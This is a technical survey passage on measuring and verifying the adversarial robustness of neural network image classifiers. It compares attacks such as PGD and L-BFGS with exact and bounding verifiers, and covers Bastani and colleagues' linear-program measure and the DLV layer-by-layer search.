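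Carlini and colleagues did the comparison on a network small enough to verify, an MNIST digit classifier with 97% accuracy and three layers of 24 hidden neurons. They ran 90 searches, one for each of the nine wrong labels on ten test images. Each search began with the Carlini and Wagner attack, which produced an adversarial example with the chosen label. That example's distance from the original image was an upper limit on the minimum distance, and the lower limit was zero. They then used Reluplex, a sound and complete solver for ReLU networks, to check whether an adversarial example existed within a distance between the two limits. They lowered the upper limit if Reluplex found one and raised the lower limit if it proved there was none, repeating this until the limits were less than 0.001 apart.

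They did the same for a second copy of the network that had undergone adversarial training. They also measured L1 distance, the sum of the absolute changes to all the pixels. Reluplex did not support L1 distance, so they built it out of ReLUs, using the identity |z| = ReLU(2z) − z. The extra ReLU for every pixel slows the solver considerably. The table covers only the searches that finished.

| Network | Distance | Searches finished | Average distance, attack | Average distance, proved minimum | Average improvement |
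|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | L∞ | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
| Ordinary | L1 | 6 of 90 | 1.94 | 1.731 | 34.9% |
| Adversarially trained | L∞ | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |
| Adversarially trained | L1 | 64 of 90 | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6.3% |

Excluding the six L1 searches on the ordinary network, which are too few to mean much, the attack came within about 12% of the minimum on average. This strongly supports the reply, since an error of that size hardly matters to someone comparing two defences. The proved distances also confirmed what attacks had suggested about adversarial training. In the 35 L∞ searches that finished on both networks, adversarial training raised the average minimum from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. No future attack can change that result for those images and labels. The proofs also showed that in seven of the 35 cases the nearest adversarial example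 was closer on the adversarially trained network, by 12.8% on average.

Some of the attack's misses were much larger than average. Carlini and colleagues found many cases in which the true minimum was 30% or 40% below the attack's distance. For one image of a 9 on the adversarially trained network, the proved minima were 21% to 47% better than the attack's results. When the attack did badly for one target label, it often did badly for others on the same image, because the gradient initially led away from the nearest example. Taking random steps before the attack did not help much, and although a small step towards the true minimum did help, an attacker would need to know where that minimum was to take it.

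These gaps can make a claim of local robustness wrong. If an attack finds its closest example at 0.042 and the true minimum is 0.038, a test at 0.040 will find nothing even though an adversarial example exists within that distance. The comparison may also make the attack look better than it is. On the ordinary network, 52 of the 90 L∞ searches ran out of time. The average attack distance was 0.063 over all 90 searches and 0.042 over those that finished, so the solver mostly completed the cases where an adversarial example was close by. It is unknown how close the attack came to the true minimum in the other cases.

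A more recent comparison reflects worse on a common attack and better on search. *E-Globe* (Li, Kazi and colleagues, 2026) compared estimates of the lowest margin within a fixed L∞ distance, using the first 100 CIFAR-10 cases and a network with 57% accuracy. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the attack tested, takes repeated gradient steps and returns to the permitted region whenever it leaves. On average, the lowest margin it found was 0.17 above the reference minimum at a distance of 0.01, and 0.20 above it at 0.03. A slower search included in E-Globe, which represents every ReLU exactly, came within 0.0005 and 0.003 of the reference minimum at the same distances.

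PGD took two thousandths of a second on average, so this was a light version of the attack. Many runs of the exact solver hit a limit of 2,500 seconds, so some of the reference values may not be true minima. Li and colleagues also report that PGD gave a valid bound in only 21% of cases at the smaller distance and 42% at the larger. They count a bound as valid only when PGD finds a counterexample, and some of the other cases may not have had one, so these percentages may understate how often PGD succeeds when a counterexample exists.

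E-Globe's slower search is a kind of attack. It returns a real input and the margin there, but doesn't guarantee that no other input has a lower margin. Its results support the view that a good search can get very close to the true minimum. But a tester can learn that PGD was well off and the other search was nearly exact only by comparing both with a solver that can prove a minimum. Without that comparison, the tester knows only that the lower of the two margins is closer to the minimum.

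A standard attack also overestimates robustness much more on some networks than on others. *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019) describes an MNIST classifier, adversarially trained against L∞ changes, whose robust accuracy was over 22% higher when estimated with PGD than with a stronger attack.

### Planted counterexamples

Strong attacks can also fail on networks that are known to contain adversarial examples. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) built such networks for *SoundnessBench*, to test verifiers. They generated random inputs of 10 to 75 numbers, defined a box around each in L∞ distance, and picked a point near the edge of the box. They trained the network to mislabel that point by a narrow margin while resisting attacks everywhere else in the box. They planted 260 adversarial examples this way across 26 networks, then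 searched each box using PGD with 1,000 restarts and 5,000 steps, followed by AutoAttack. The attacks found no adversarial examples in 206 of the 260 boxes.

The planted points are hard to find because they sit in tiny pockets. In one network with 25 inputs and a region of half-width 0.5, moving a planted point by an average of 0.00026 was enough to restore the correct label. A cube with a half-width of 0.00026 would fill about 10⁻⁸² of the region, though a real pocket may extend further in some directions. The result shows that an attack can fail on all 1,000 restarts even when an adversarial example is known to exist. It doesn't show how often ordinary training produces such pockets, because Zhou and colleagues designed these networks to hide counterexamples.

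The same benchmark exposed faults in three of the four verifiers tested. α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and an older version of Marabou each reported proofs of robustness for some regions that contained a planted counterexample. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT shared a component that was written as if two settings of an averaging layer were always equal, so it computed wrong bounds without warning when they differed. Its developers fixed the error after seeing the test cases. The cause of Marabou's errors remained unknown.

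A claimed proof is therefore only as reliable as the program that produced it. Developers can find and correct bugs in that program, but a failed attack leaves open whether an adversarial example exists, even when the attack's code is perfect. The annual verification competition has since adopted the benchmark. Kaulen and colleagues note that every instance in the 2025 benchmark had a counterexample, so any claim of a proof probably meant a bug. The benchmark returned in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) with an additional type of network.

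### What can prove absence

A proof has to cover every point in B. Complete verifiers can do this, but the problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks, and these verifiers take exponential time in the worst case. Faster methods compute a lower bound on the margin over B. If the bound is positive, the label cannot change anywhere in B. A negative bound, like a failed attack, does not settle whether B contains an adversarial example, because the bound may be loose.

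Such bounds can be very loose. Li and colleagues compared three fast bounding methods with the exact minimum margin on ten MNIST images. At an L∞ distance of 0.01, the bounds were too low by 0.5 to 2.6 on average. At 0.1, they were too low by 36 to 68, while E-Globe's search for bad inputs was off by 0.43. Although the bounds were much less accurate than the search in this test, a fast bounding method rules out every adversarial example in B when its proof succeeds.

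Szegedy and colleagues proposed one of the simplest bounds of this kind in the same paper that introduced adversarial examples. It limits how much each layer can enlarge a change in its input. A ReLU layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights W, adds constants b and applies ReLU:

φ(x) = ReLU(Wx + b).

Suppose the input changes from x to x + r. The constants cancel when one subtracts the two results, which leaves a difference of Wr before the ReLU. Applying ReLU to two numbers never moves them further apart, so

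‖φ(x + r) − φ(x)‖ ≤ ‖Wr‖ ≤ ‖W‖·‖r‖,

where ‖W‖, the operator norm, is the largest factor by which W can stretch any vector. For L2 distance, this is the largest singular value of W.

The change that leaves one layer is the change that enters the next. In a network of K layers, an initial change of size ‖r‖ can therefore grow to at most

‖W₁‖·‖W₂‖·…·‖W_K‖·‖r‖.

The product of the norms is a Lipschitz constant L for the whole network. Max-pooling layers, which keep only the largest value in each small patch, do not enlarge changes either, so they do not increase the product. If L bounds the change in the margin per unit of distance and the margin at x is m, the label cannot change at any distance from x below m/L.

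In the small network, the hidden layer has an L∞ norm of 1 and the output layer, with weights of −1 and −4, has a norm of 5. Their product, 5, is the same Lipschitz constant as before, so the certified radius is again 0.2, while the exact radius is 0.36. For L2 distance, the output layer's norm is √17 and the certified radius is 1/√17, or about 0.24, while the exact radius is 0.44.

The bound falls short because it assumes the network is at its steepest everywhere. The factor of 4 applies only once x2 exceeds 0.2 and its ReLU becomes active, but the bound includes it from the start. This subtracts 0.8 of margin that the network never loses, and 0.8/5 is the missing 0.16.

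Deeper networks add a second source of error. Suppose one layer multiplies its first input by 10 and its second by 1, and the next layer does the reverse. Each layer has a norm of 10, so the product of the norms is 100. But the two layers together multiply both inputs by 10, so their combined norm is only 10. Multiplying the norms gives the right answer only if the direction each layer stretches most is also the one the next layer stretches most, and the error can multiply from layer to layer.

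Szegedy and colleagues computed the L2 norms for AlexNet, which has five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones. Leaving aside its normalisation layers, the product is

2.75 × 10 × 7 × 7.5 × 11 × 3.12 × 4 × 4 ≈ 790,000.

This bounds the change in the whole list of scores. A margin is the difference between two scores, so it can change by up to √2 times as much, or about 1.1 million per unit of L2 distance. If the predicted class leads by 10, the certified radius is roughly 0.000009. With pixel values between 0 and 1, the smallest possible change to an 8-bit image, one level in one colour value of one pixel, moves it by 1/255, or 0.0039. That is more than 400 times the certified radius, so the certified region contains no other 8-bit image. The predicted class would need a lead of about 4,400 to cover that change.

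The attack on AlexNet had produced an average distortion of 0.0065 per pixel value, which is an L2 distance of about 2.5 for a 224 by 224 pixel image in three colours. The nearest adversarial example therefore lay at a distance between 0.000009 and 2.5, a range far too wide to be useful. Szegedy and colleagues wrote that small bounds guarantee that no adversarial examples can appear, but large bounds do not imply that they exist. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018) describes the product of layer constants as often very loose.

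Interval bound propagation, a tighter method, keeps track of where the input is. It starts with the lowest and highest value of each input in B and works out the lowest and highest value of each neuron, layer by layer. In the small network with inputs between −t and t, the first ReLU is at most 1 + t. The second is zero until t reaches 0.2 and at most t − 0.2 after that. For t above 0.2, the lowest possible margin is therefore 1.8 − 5t, which reaches zero at the exact answer, t = 0.36. The result is exact only because each ReLU depends on a different input. In general, the method treats the neurons in a layer as if they could all take their worst values together, so the intervals become too wide from layer to layer.

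Researchers now deal with loose bounds largely by training networks to suit the bounds. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) describes certified training, which minimises an upper bound on the worst loss within B. Adversarial training minimises only the loss at the points an attack has found. Certified training makes networks easier to verify but often less accurate on unaltered images. The most successful recent methods combine an attack with interval bounds during training, and a verifier then checks the finished network.

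Melis and colleagues call adversarially trained networks generally difficult to verify. This seems to conflict with the earlier experiment, in which Reluplex finished 81 searches on the adversarially trained network and only 38 on the ordinary one. Carlini and colleagues could not explain the difference. They counted the ReLUs that switched phase between each image and its adversarial example, to check whether adversarial training had made the network more linear, and found no significant change. Their network was also very small by current standards.

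Lipschitz bounds can benefit from training in the same way. Szegedy and colleagues suggested penalising the norm of each layer. If training keeps every norm at or below 1, the product of the norms cannot exceed 1 at any depth, and a lead of 1 over every rival class certifies an L2 radius of 1/√2, or about 0.71. Checking an image then takes a single run of the network, without a search or a solver. However, the scores can change only slowly from one image to another, so the network has to separate the classes without steep slopes. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) still lists Lipschitz bounds as a way to certify robustness, alongside neural network verifiers and randomized smoothing, whose certificates are probabilistic. Lipschitz bounds remain useful for networks whose layers keep the product small. For a network trained without that aim, such as AlexNet,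 the guarantee is sound but the certified radius is almost zero.

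## Measuring robustness with linear programs

In 2016, researchers usually tested a defence with the same attack they had used to build it. They ran the attack on a network, added the resulting adversarial examples to the training set, trained the network further, and ran the attack again. If it succeeded less often, they concluded that the network had become more robust. Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints*, objected that such a network may have overfitted to that attack, and that a different algorithm may still find as many adversarial examples as before.

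One case Bastani and colleagues cited was the adversarial training of Goodfellow and colleagues, who had used the gradient sign method both to produce the training examples and to measure the improvement. Bastani and colleagues wanted a measure of robustness that does not depend on the choice of attack. A security team could use it, for example, to judge how easily someone might fool a face-recognition login system.

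### Distance, frequency and severity

Szegedy and colleagues had already searched for the nearest adversarial example. Bastani and colleagues gave its distance a formal definition. They call a network f (x*, ε)-robust if it is locally robust at the image x* up to an L∞ distance of ε. The pointwise robustness of f at x* is then

ρ(f, x*) = inf{ε ≥ 0 : f is not (x*, ε)-robust},

where inf, the greatest lower bound, is in effect the smallest such ε. For the small network from the first section, ρ at the origin is 0.36. The definition compares labels with the network's own label for x*, so an image that the network consistently gets wrong still counts as robust.

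Two statistics summarise ρ over many images. Both use a threshold ε, beyond which adversarial examples no longer matter. Bastani and colleagues set it at 20 on the pixel scale from 0 to 255. The adversarial frequency is the share of images that have an adversarial example within the threshold:

φ(f, ε) = Pr[ρ(f, x*) ≤ ε].

The adversarial severity is the average distance to the nearest adversarial example, counting only those images:

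μ(f, ε) = E[ρ(f, x*) | ρ(f, x*) ≤ ε].

A small μ is bad, because it means that very small changes are enough.

The two statistics can rank networks differently. Suppose that, out of ten test images, network A has adversarial examples within the threshold for four, at distances 17, 18, 19 and 20. Its frequency is 40% and its severity is 18.5. Network B has an adversarial example for only one image, at distance 2, so its frequency is 10% and its severity is 2. Network B fails less often, but a much smaller change can make it fail. Bastani and colleagues consider frequency more important and use severity to compare networks with similar frequencies.

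Severity can also get worse when a network improves. If a network has adversarial examples at distances 4, 16 and 19, its severity is 13. Suppose further training moves the examples at 16 and 19 beyond the threshold and leaves the one at 4 unchanged. The severity then falls to 4, even though the network has not become less robust on any image.

### Writing the network as constraints

To compute ρ, Bastani and colleagues describe the network as a list of conditions on its inputs, its outputs and every value in between. A layer that multiplies by weights and adds constants gives one linear equation per neuron. A ReLU with input z and output y gives a choice between two cases:

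(z < 0 and y = 0) or (z ≥ 0 and y = z).

The encoding treats convolutional layers like ordinary weighted layers, and max-pooling layers like ReLUs. A final set of inequalities requires the score of a chosen label ℓ to be at least as high as every other score. Apart from ties, an input x satisfies all these conditions exactly when the network gives it the label ℓ.

Linear conditions can also express the distance. One adds a variable ε, requires −ε ≤ xᵢ − x*ᵢ ≤ ε for every input value i, and minimizes ε. Doing this for each rival label and keeping the smallest answer gives ρ exactly.

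The word "or" makes the problem hard. A linear program needs a convex set of permitted points, meaning that the straight line between any two of them stays inside the set. The condition "x ≥ 0 or y ≥ 0" permits (−2, 1) and (1, −2) but not their midpoint, (−0.5, −0.5), so the set it defines is not convex. Each ReLU adds another "or" condition.

### Staying in one linear region

Bastani and colleagues remove every "or" by choosing the case that holds at the starting image. They run the network on x* once, record which ReLUs are active, and require every ReLU to stay in the same phase. Only linear conditions joined by "and" remain, so an ordinary linear programming solver can handle them. The search covers only the linear region that contains x*. They considered this a sensible place to look because Goodfellow and colleagues had attributed adversarial examples to the linearity of networks.

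The formula printed in the paper for this step swaps the two ReLU cases. It makes an inactive ReLU pass on its negative input and an active one output zero. If z* is the input that the ReLU receives at the starting image, the correct conditions are:

- if z* ≤ 0, require z ≤ 0 and y = 0;
- if z* > 0, require z ≥ 0 and y = z.

The paper's own general formula for a ReLU has the cases the right way round, as does the restatement of the method in the survey *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019). The small network also exposes the slip. Its margin is

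m = 2 − ReLU(x1 + 1) − 4·ReLU(x2 − 0.2).

At the origin, the swapped cases would give the two ReLUs outputs of 0 and −0.2, so m would be 2.8 instead of the true margin of 1. The swap is probably a printing error, since a program built that way would compute the wrong scores even for the starting image.

With the correct cases, the ReLU on x1 must stay active and the ReLU on x2 must stay inactive, so m = 1 − x1. The linear program is to

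minimise ε subject to −ε ≤ x1 ≤ ε, −ε ≤ x2 ≤ ε, x1 ≥ −1, x2 ≤ 0.2 and 1 − x1 ≤ 0.

The program returns ε = 1, reached for example at (1, 0). The true distance is 0.36, reached at (0.36, 0.36), where the margin is zero. The condition x2 ≤ 0.2 excludes that point, so the program's answer is almost three times the true distance.

### Two shortcuts

A linear program for an image classifier has an inequality for every ReLU, but most of them don't affect the answer. In the paper's example of a network with eight hidden units, six of the eight inequalities had no effect on the shape of the region. Bastani and colleagues therefore solve the program with only the equations, add any inequalities the solution violates, and solve again. On the small network, the solver might first return (1, 0.5), which violates x2 ≤ 0.2. After that inequality is added, it returns a valid point such as (1, 0) without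 ever needing x1 ≥ −1.

This procedure gives the same minimum as the full program. Leaving out inequalities cannot raise the minimum, so a solution that still satisfies all of them must be optimal for the full program. On LeNet, a small convolutional network for digits, the procedure cut the time per image from more than two minutes to about 1.5 seconds. For the 60,000 MNIST training images, processed one after another, this reduces the total time from more than 80 days to roughly 25 hours.

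The other shortcut does affect the answer, because ρ is the smallest distance over all rival labels and Bastani and colleagues try only the label with the second-highest score. Suppose a network labels an image "3", with a lead of 1 over "8" and 2 over "5". If a change of L∞ size t can reduce the lead over "8" by at most t but the lead over "5" by 10t, the nearest "8" is at distance 1 and the nearest "5" is at distance 0.2. The method would try only "8" and report 1 instead of 0.2.

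### An estimate that errs in one direction

Searching only one region and one label can miss adversarial examples, but any it finds are real. The estimate ρ̂ is therefore at least as large as ρ, and a frequency calculated from it is either correct or too low. This makes the method an attack, and *A Geometrical Approach to Evaluate the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2023) groups it with DeepFool. Huang and colleagues objected that it checks only an approximation of robustness.

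The program may also have no solution. Pixel values have limits, and if the small network's inputs had to stay between −0.8 and 0.8, no point in the starting region would have a different label, but the adversarial examples just beyond distance 0.36 would still exist. The paper defines ρ̂ as infinite when the program has no solution, so the image counts as robust.

Such an estimate does not prove robustness, although *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* lists the method, under the name ILP, among the verifiers it describes as sound. According to the rule stated there, robustness holds if the point found by the program lies outside the region to be checked. For the small network and the square of half-width 0.5 around the origin, the program finds a point at distance 1. This point is outside the square, so the network would count as robust under the rule. But the margin is −0.7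 at (0.5, 0.5), a corner of the square, so the network is not robust on that region.

We can prove a bound on ρ from a single region if we also measure the distance to the region's edge. *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (2018) shows that if the nearest label change in the region is closer than the edge, its distance is exactly ρ. If the edge is closer, the distance to the edge is a lower bound on ρ, because the label cannot change before the input leaves the region. In the small network, the edge x2 = 0.2 is at distance 0.2, so we can bound ρ between 0.2 and 1 using only the starting region.

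### Restriction and relaxation

Bastani and colleagues call their approximation a convex restriction and contrast it with a convex relaxation, which enlarges the set of permitted values until it is convex. An exact method published a year later makes the contrast easy to see. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, replace the "or" with a variable a that must be 0 or 1. If the input z of a ReLU lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, its output y satisfies

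y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·a and y ≤ z − l·(1 − a).

Setting a = 1 forces y = z, and setting a = 0 forces y = 0. A solver that tries both values where necessary can find the exact distance. Fixing a at its value for the starting image gives the restriction. Letting a take any value between 0 and 1 gives a relaxation, which is a linear program but allows outputs that a ReLU cannot produce.

Consider the ReLU on x2 in the small network, with both inputs between −0.5 and 0.5. Its input lies between −0.7 and 0.3, and the relaxation allows its output to be as high as 0.3·x2 + 0.15. At the origin the true output is 0, but the relaxation allows 0.15. The lowest margin it permits is

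1 − x1 − 4·(0.3·x2 + 0.15) = 0.4 − x1 − 1.2·x2,

which reaches zero at x1 = x2 = 0.4/2.2, or about 0.18.

| Treatment of the ReLU on x2 | Distance reported | Possible error |
|---|---|---|
| Keep it inactive (restriction) | 1 | too large |
| Allow either phase (exact) | 0.36 | none |
| Allow outputs in between (relaxation) | 0.18 | too small |

The relaxation proves that the label cannot change at any distance below 0.18. How much it can prove depends on the size of the starting square. With a half-width of 0.3 it proves robustness throughout the square, but with a half-width of 1 it proves nothing, because it allows a negative margin even at the origin.

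Relaxations are often loose on real networks too. Tjeng and colleagues found that, on small MNIST networks, the best lower bound from the incomplete verifiers they tested was less than half the true L∞ distance. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) identifies a limit on how tight a relaxation can be if it treats the network layer by layer. A loose relaxation is still more useful than a restriction to someone who needs a guarantee, though a restriction is better for retraining a network because each solution is a real adversarial example.

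### LeNet under two attacks

Bastani and colleagues compared their linear program with the L-BFGS attack of Szegedy and colleagues on a version of LeNet that used ReLUs. They then fine-tuned the network by adding adversarial examples for the training images to the training set and continuing training at a reduced learning rate. They did this separately with each method, for one and two rounds, and measured the robustness of every resulting network with both methods.

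| Network | Test accuracy | Frequency, L-BFGS | Frequency, linear program | Severity, L-BFGS | Severity, linear program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.08% | 1.32% | 7.15% | 11.9 | 12.4 |
| L-BFGS, one round | 99.14% | 1.02% | 6.89% | 11.0 | 12.3 |
| L-BFGS, two rounds | 99.15% | 0.99% | 6.97% | 10.9 | 12.4 |
| Linear program, one round | 99.17% | 1.18% | 5.40% | 12.8 | 12.2 |
| Linear program, two rounds | 99.23% | 1.12% | 5.03% | 12.2 | 11.7 |

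On the original network, the linear program found adversarial examples within the threshold for more than five times as many images as L-BFGS did. Both attacks took about 1.5 seconds per image. Neither can overstate how many images have such examples, so the higher figure is closer to the true one.

The gradient sign method did far worse. With a step of 20, it found one adversarial example among the 10,000 test images and four among the 60,000 training images. Someone relying on it would have estimated the frequency at 0.01%. It cannot measure severity, because every example it finds is exactly 20 away from the original image.

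Some of the gap between L-BFGS and the linear program may come from the choice of distance. Bastani and colleagues describe the L-BFGS attack as minimising L∞ distance, but Szegedy and colleagues minimised L2 distance. If the public tool used for the comparison also minimised L2 distance, its examples would tend to be further away in L∞ distance than necessary.

The rows for L-BFGS fine-tuning show overfitting. Two rounds reduced the frequency measured by L-BFGS by a quarter, from 1.32% to 0.99%, but the frequency measured by the linear program fell only from 7.15% to 6.97%. Testing the defence only with L-BFGS would have made it look much more effective than it was. Fine-tuning with the linear program reduced the frequency on both measures, though the L-BFGS measure fell by only 20 images in 10,000.

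The comparison between the two defences is less certain. After two rounds, each network had the lower frequency under the attack used to fine-tune it, the pattern Bastani and colleagues had warned about. The linear program is the better attack here, but its frequencies of 5.03% and 6.97% are only lower bounds, so they do not prove which true frequency is smaller. An exact verifier, or at least an attack not used in training, would have allowed a fairer comparison.

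The two defences also used training examples of different strength. To keep the examples adversarial after rounding to whole pixel values, Bastani and colleagues required the wrong label to win by a minimum margin. They set this margin at 3.0 for the linear program and 0.15 for L-BFGS, because L-BFGS found far fewer examples with a higher setting. Even so, rounding errors affected 8.3% of the examples on the training set. The network fine-tuned with the linear program was therefore trained on examples misclassified by a wider margin, which may explain part of its advantage.

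The severity figures are hard to interpret. Fine-tuning with the linear program lowered severity, as measured by the linear program, from 12.4 to 11.7. This could be a deterioration, or it may just mean that the examples near the threshold moved beyond it and only the closer ones were still counted.

### A larger network

The method also worked on network-in-network, a 23-layer CIFAR-10 classifier with 91.31% test accuracy. Each image took 10 to 15 seconds on an eight-core processor. The adversarial frequency was 61.5% and the severity was 2.82, so most images had an adversarial example within the threshold, typically about three brightness levels away.

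One round of fine-tuning reduced the frequency to 59.6% and raised the severity to 3.88. Test accuracy fell by about one percentage point, to 90.35%. Bastani and colleagues concluded that a significant improvement would need new techniques. The measurement is more convincing than the defence. The measured frequency is a lower bound, and it was above 60% before fine-tuning, so the network clearly lacked local robustness at this threshold.

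### Beyond the starting region

Croce and Hein (2018), in *A randomized gradient-free attack on ReLU networks*, address the method's main weakness by searching more regions. They solve the same kind of problem in up to 1,531 linear regions, using L2 distance, which makes each problem a quadratic program. They begin in the region that contains the image, and note that it holds the nearest adversarial example only in some cases. They then pick random points, some near the best examples found so far, and search the regions that contain them. Moving from one region to its neighbours is impractical because the best point in a region usually lies where many regions meet.

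On two small MNIST networks, this search found the minimum distance for all 50 test images, according to an exact solver that took over 1,000 seconds per image. L-BFGS gave distances that were on average 27% too large on one network and 2% too large on the other. On 16 of 18 larger networks, Croce and Hein found closer adversarial examples on average than the Carlini and Wagner attack. Repeating the search on images where it had done badly kept improving the results, so a single run had not always reached the minimum. *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* adds that some linear regions are large enough to contain two images that look quite different.

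Jordan, Lewis and Dimakis (2019), in *Provable Certificates for Adversarial Examples*, use Bastani and colleagues' definition of pointwise robustness and start their search in the same region. Their algorithm, GeoCert, keeps a list of region edges and places where the label changes, sorted by distance from the image. It repeatedly takes the closest item. If that item is an edge, GeoCert crosses it and adds the boundaries of the next region to the list. If it is a change of label, GeoCert stops, because the search order guarantees that no closer change exists.

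On the small network, the starting region has an edge at distance 0.2 and a change of label at distance 1. GeoCert crosses the edge and finds a change of label at 0.36 on the other side. That change is now the closest item, so the search ends with 0.36 as the exact answer. If GeoCert had run out of time after the first step, it would still have proved a lower bound of 0.2.

GeoCert is practical only for small networks. Jordan and colleagues tested it on classifiers that separate 1s from 7s. On one with 40 ReLUs, GeoCert took 4.0 seconds per image to find the exact L∞ distance, while mixed-integer programming took 0.7 seconds. On larger networks, neither method finished within five minutes, but GeoCert proved larger lower bounds on the distance. *FairProof* (2024), a method for certifying that a network is fair, uses GeoCert to compute pointwise robustness.

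Mixed-integer programming made it possible to compute an exact frequency for much larger networks. Tjeng and colleagues used adversarial test accuracy, the share of test images on which no permitted change causes a mistake, and credited the measure to Bastani and colleagues. Unlike the original frequency, it uses the true label, so images that the network misclassifies without any change also count as failures. For an MNIST classifier trained to be robust, they proved that exactly 4.38% of the test images fail at an L∞ distance of 0.1, including the 1.89% that the network already gets wrong. A strong gradient attack had found failures on 4.11% of the images.

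Checking all 10,000 images took about ten hours on eight processors. The network has 4,804 ReLUs, but for a typical image Tjeng and colleagues could prove that all but about 121 stay in one phase throughout the permitted region. Fixing the phases, as Bastani and colleagues did, would therefore have been correct for most ReLUs in this network, but an exact solver fixes only the phases it can prove constant and considers both phases for the rest. A network of the same design with ordinary adversarial training had about 546 undecided ReLUs per image. It took almost forty times as long to check, and some images remained unresolved.

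*Partition-based formulations for mixed-integer optimization of trained ReLU neural networks* (2021) removes the restriction to a single region by allowing both phases of every ReLU, but it still searches only for inputs that receive the second-likeliest label. It therefore gives the exact distance to the nearest such input, which may be larger than ρ.

The three measures also remain in use, though not always with their original definitions. *Metrics and Methods for Robustness Evaluation of Neural Networks with Generative Models* (Buzhinsky, Nerinovsky and Tripakis, 2020) applies them to changes in the internal code from which an image generator produces a picture, so a small change can alter what the picture shows. It defines severity as the average distance over all images, without a threshold, so severity can no longer get worse when every image is at least as robust as before.

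*A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (Wang, Ai and colleagues, 2024) lists all three measures but describes pointwise robustness as an upper bound obtained from attacks. That bound is the estimate ρ̂, while the original definition of pointwise robustness, ρ, is the exact distance, whether or not anyone can compute it.

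## How DLV searches a neighbourhood layer by layer

Bastani and colleagues made robustness easier to estimate by considering only one linear region. Later, in October 2016, Huang and colleagues described DLV (Deep Learning Verification), a program that searches the whole neighbourhood of an image. It picks a finite set of points in the neighbourhood and checks the label at each one, then repeats the search on the values inside the network, one layer after another. Huang and colleagues presented the method in 2017 at CAV, a conference on computer-aided verification.

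Huang's slides for a later talk, *Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, list the obstacles. A neighbourhood contains infinitely many points and has many dimensions, and the network is so non-linear that failures may occur only in small regions. DLV reduces the infinitely many points to finitely many by moving in steps of a fixed size. This is safe only if no failure lies between one step and the next.

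### Steps and ladders

For a given image, the outputs of all the neurons in a layer form that layer's activation. An activation is a point with one dimension per neuron. Layer 0 is the image, so its dimensions are the pixel values.

A region is a set of activations around the activation of the chosen image x, and the method assumes all of them should have the same label. The network is safe for x and that region if every activation in the region leads to the same label. When the region is in layer 0, this safety condition is local robustness.

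A manipulation is a permitted step from one activation to another that changes some or all of the dimensions by fixed amounts. Manipulations are meant to model things like scratches, bad camera angles or weather. Each step spans a box containing every point whose coordinates lie between those of the step's two ends. In two dimensions, a step from (0, 0) to (0.2, 0.2) spans a square, while a step from (0, 0) to (0.2, 0) spans only a line segment.

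A set of manipulations is valid at a point if the point lies in the interior of the area their boxes cover together. In two dimensions, the four diagonal steps are valid. A single diagonal step is not, because the point is at a corner of its box. Four steps along the axes are not valid either, because their boxes are line segments, which have no interior.

A ladder is a sequence of activations that starts at the activation of x. Each activation is reached from the previous one by a valid manipulation, none appears twice, and the step after the last one would leave the region. The search needs a complete set of ladders, which includes every valid manipulation from every activation in it. The boxes along the ladders must also cover the whole region. The network is safe with respect to manipulations if the label stays the same along all of these ladders.

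### What lies between the rungs

Theorem 1 of the paper states that if a network is safe for a region, it is also safe with respect to any set of manipulations in that region. Safety means the whole region has one label, and the rungs of a ladder all lie in the region, so if the label changes at any rung, the network is not safe for the region.

A verifier needs the converse, which is false without a further assumption. Consider a network with one input and the margin

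m(x) = 1 − 15·[ReLU(x − 0.2) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.3) + ReLU(x − 0.4)].

The margin m is 1 up to x = 0.2, falls linearly to −0.5 at x = 0.3, rises linearly back to 1 at x = 0.4 and stays at 1 after that. The network therefore mislabels inputs between 0.267 and 0.333. A search that starts at 0 and covers the region from −0.6 to 0.6 in steps of 0.2 visits seven points and finds m = 1 at each. The network is safe with respect to these manipulations but not over the whole region, because the search skips the mislabelled inputs between 0.2 and 0.4.

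Huang and colleagues rule this out by assuming that manipulations are minimal. A manipulation is minimal if every point along it has the same label as at least one of its two ends. In the example, the step from 0.2 to 0.4 is not minimal, because the label at 0.3 matches neither end. The step from 0.2 to 0.3 is minimal even though the label changes along it, and checking the two ends reveals the change.

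By Theorem 2, if the manipulations are minimal, safety with respect to them implies safety for the whole region. Every point of the region lies in some box. If no label changes along the ladders, both ends of that box have the same label as x, and because the manipulations are minimal, so does every point inside it.

The proof is short because it assumes that the steps are minimal. Knowing that a step is minimal requires knowing that no other label occurs within its box, which is much like the question the search was supposed to answer. Huang and colleagues accept that computing minimal manipulations is not practical, but they point out that digital images are discrete, so the steps can be refined until each changes a pixel by a single grey level. A complete search at that step size would be exact for stored images, because none lies between two neighbouring levels, but even one-level changes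 to the pixels of a digit give far too many images to check. Hidden activations also have no such smallest step.

*A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) describes DLV as guaranteed to find a misclassification if one exists, though this guarantee depends on minimality.

### How short must a step be?

The labels on the ladder don't show how fast the margin can change between its points. In the example, the slope of m never exceeds 15, so 15 is a Lipschitz constant. A margin of 1 at a point therefore guarantees the label within 1/15, or about 0.067, of that point. Two neighbouring points with a margin of 1 cover the gap between them if they are less than 0.133 apart. With steps of 0.2, the guarantee from 0.2 reaches up to 0.267 and the guarantee from 0.4 reaches down to 0.333, which leaves uncovered the stretch where the label is wrong.

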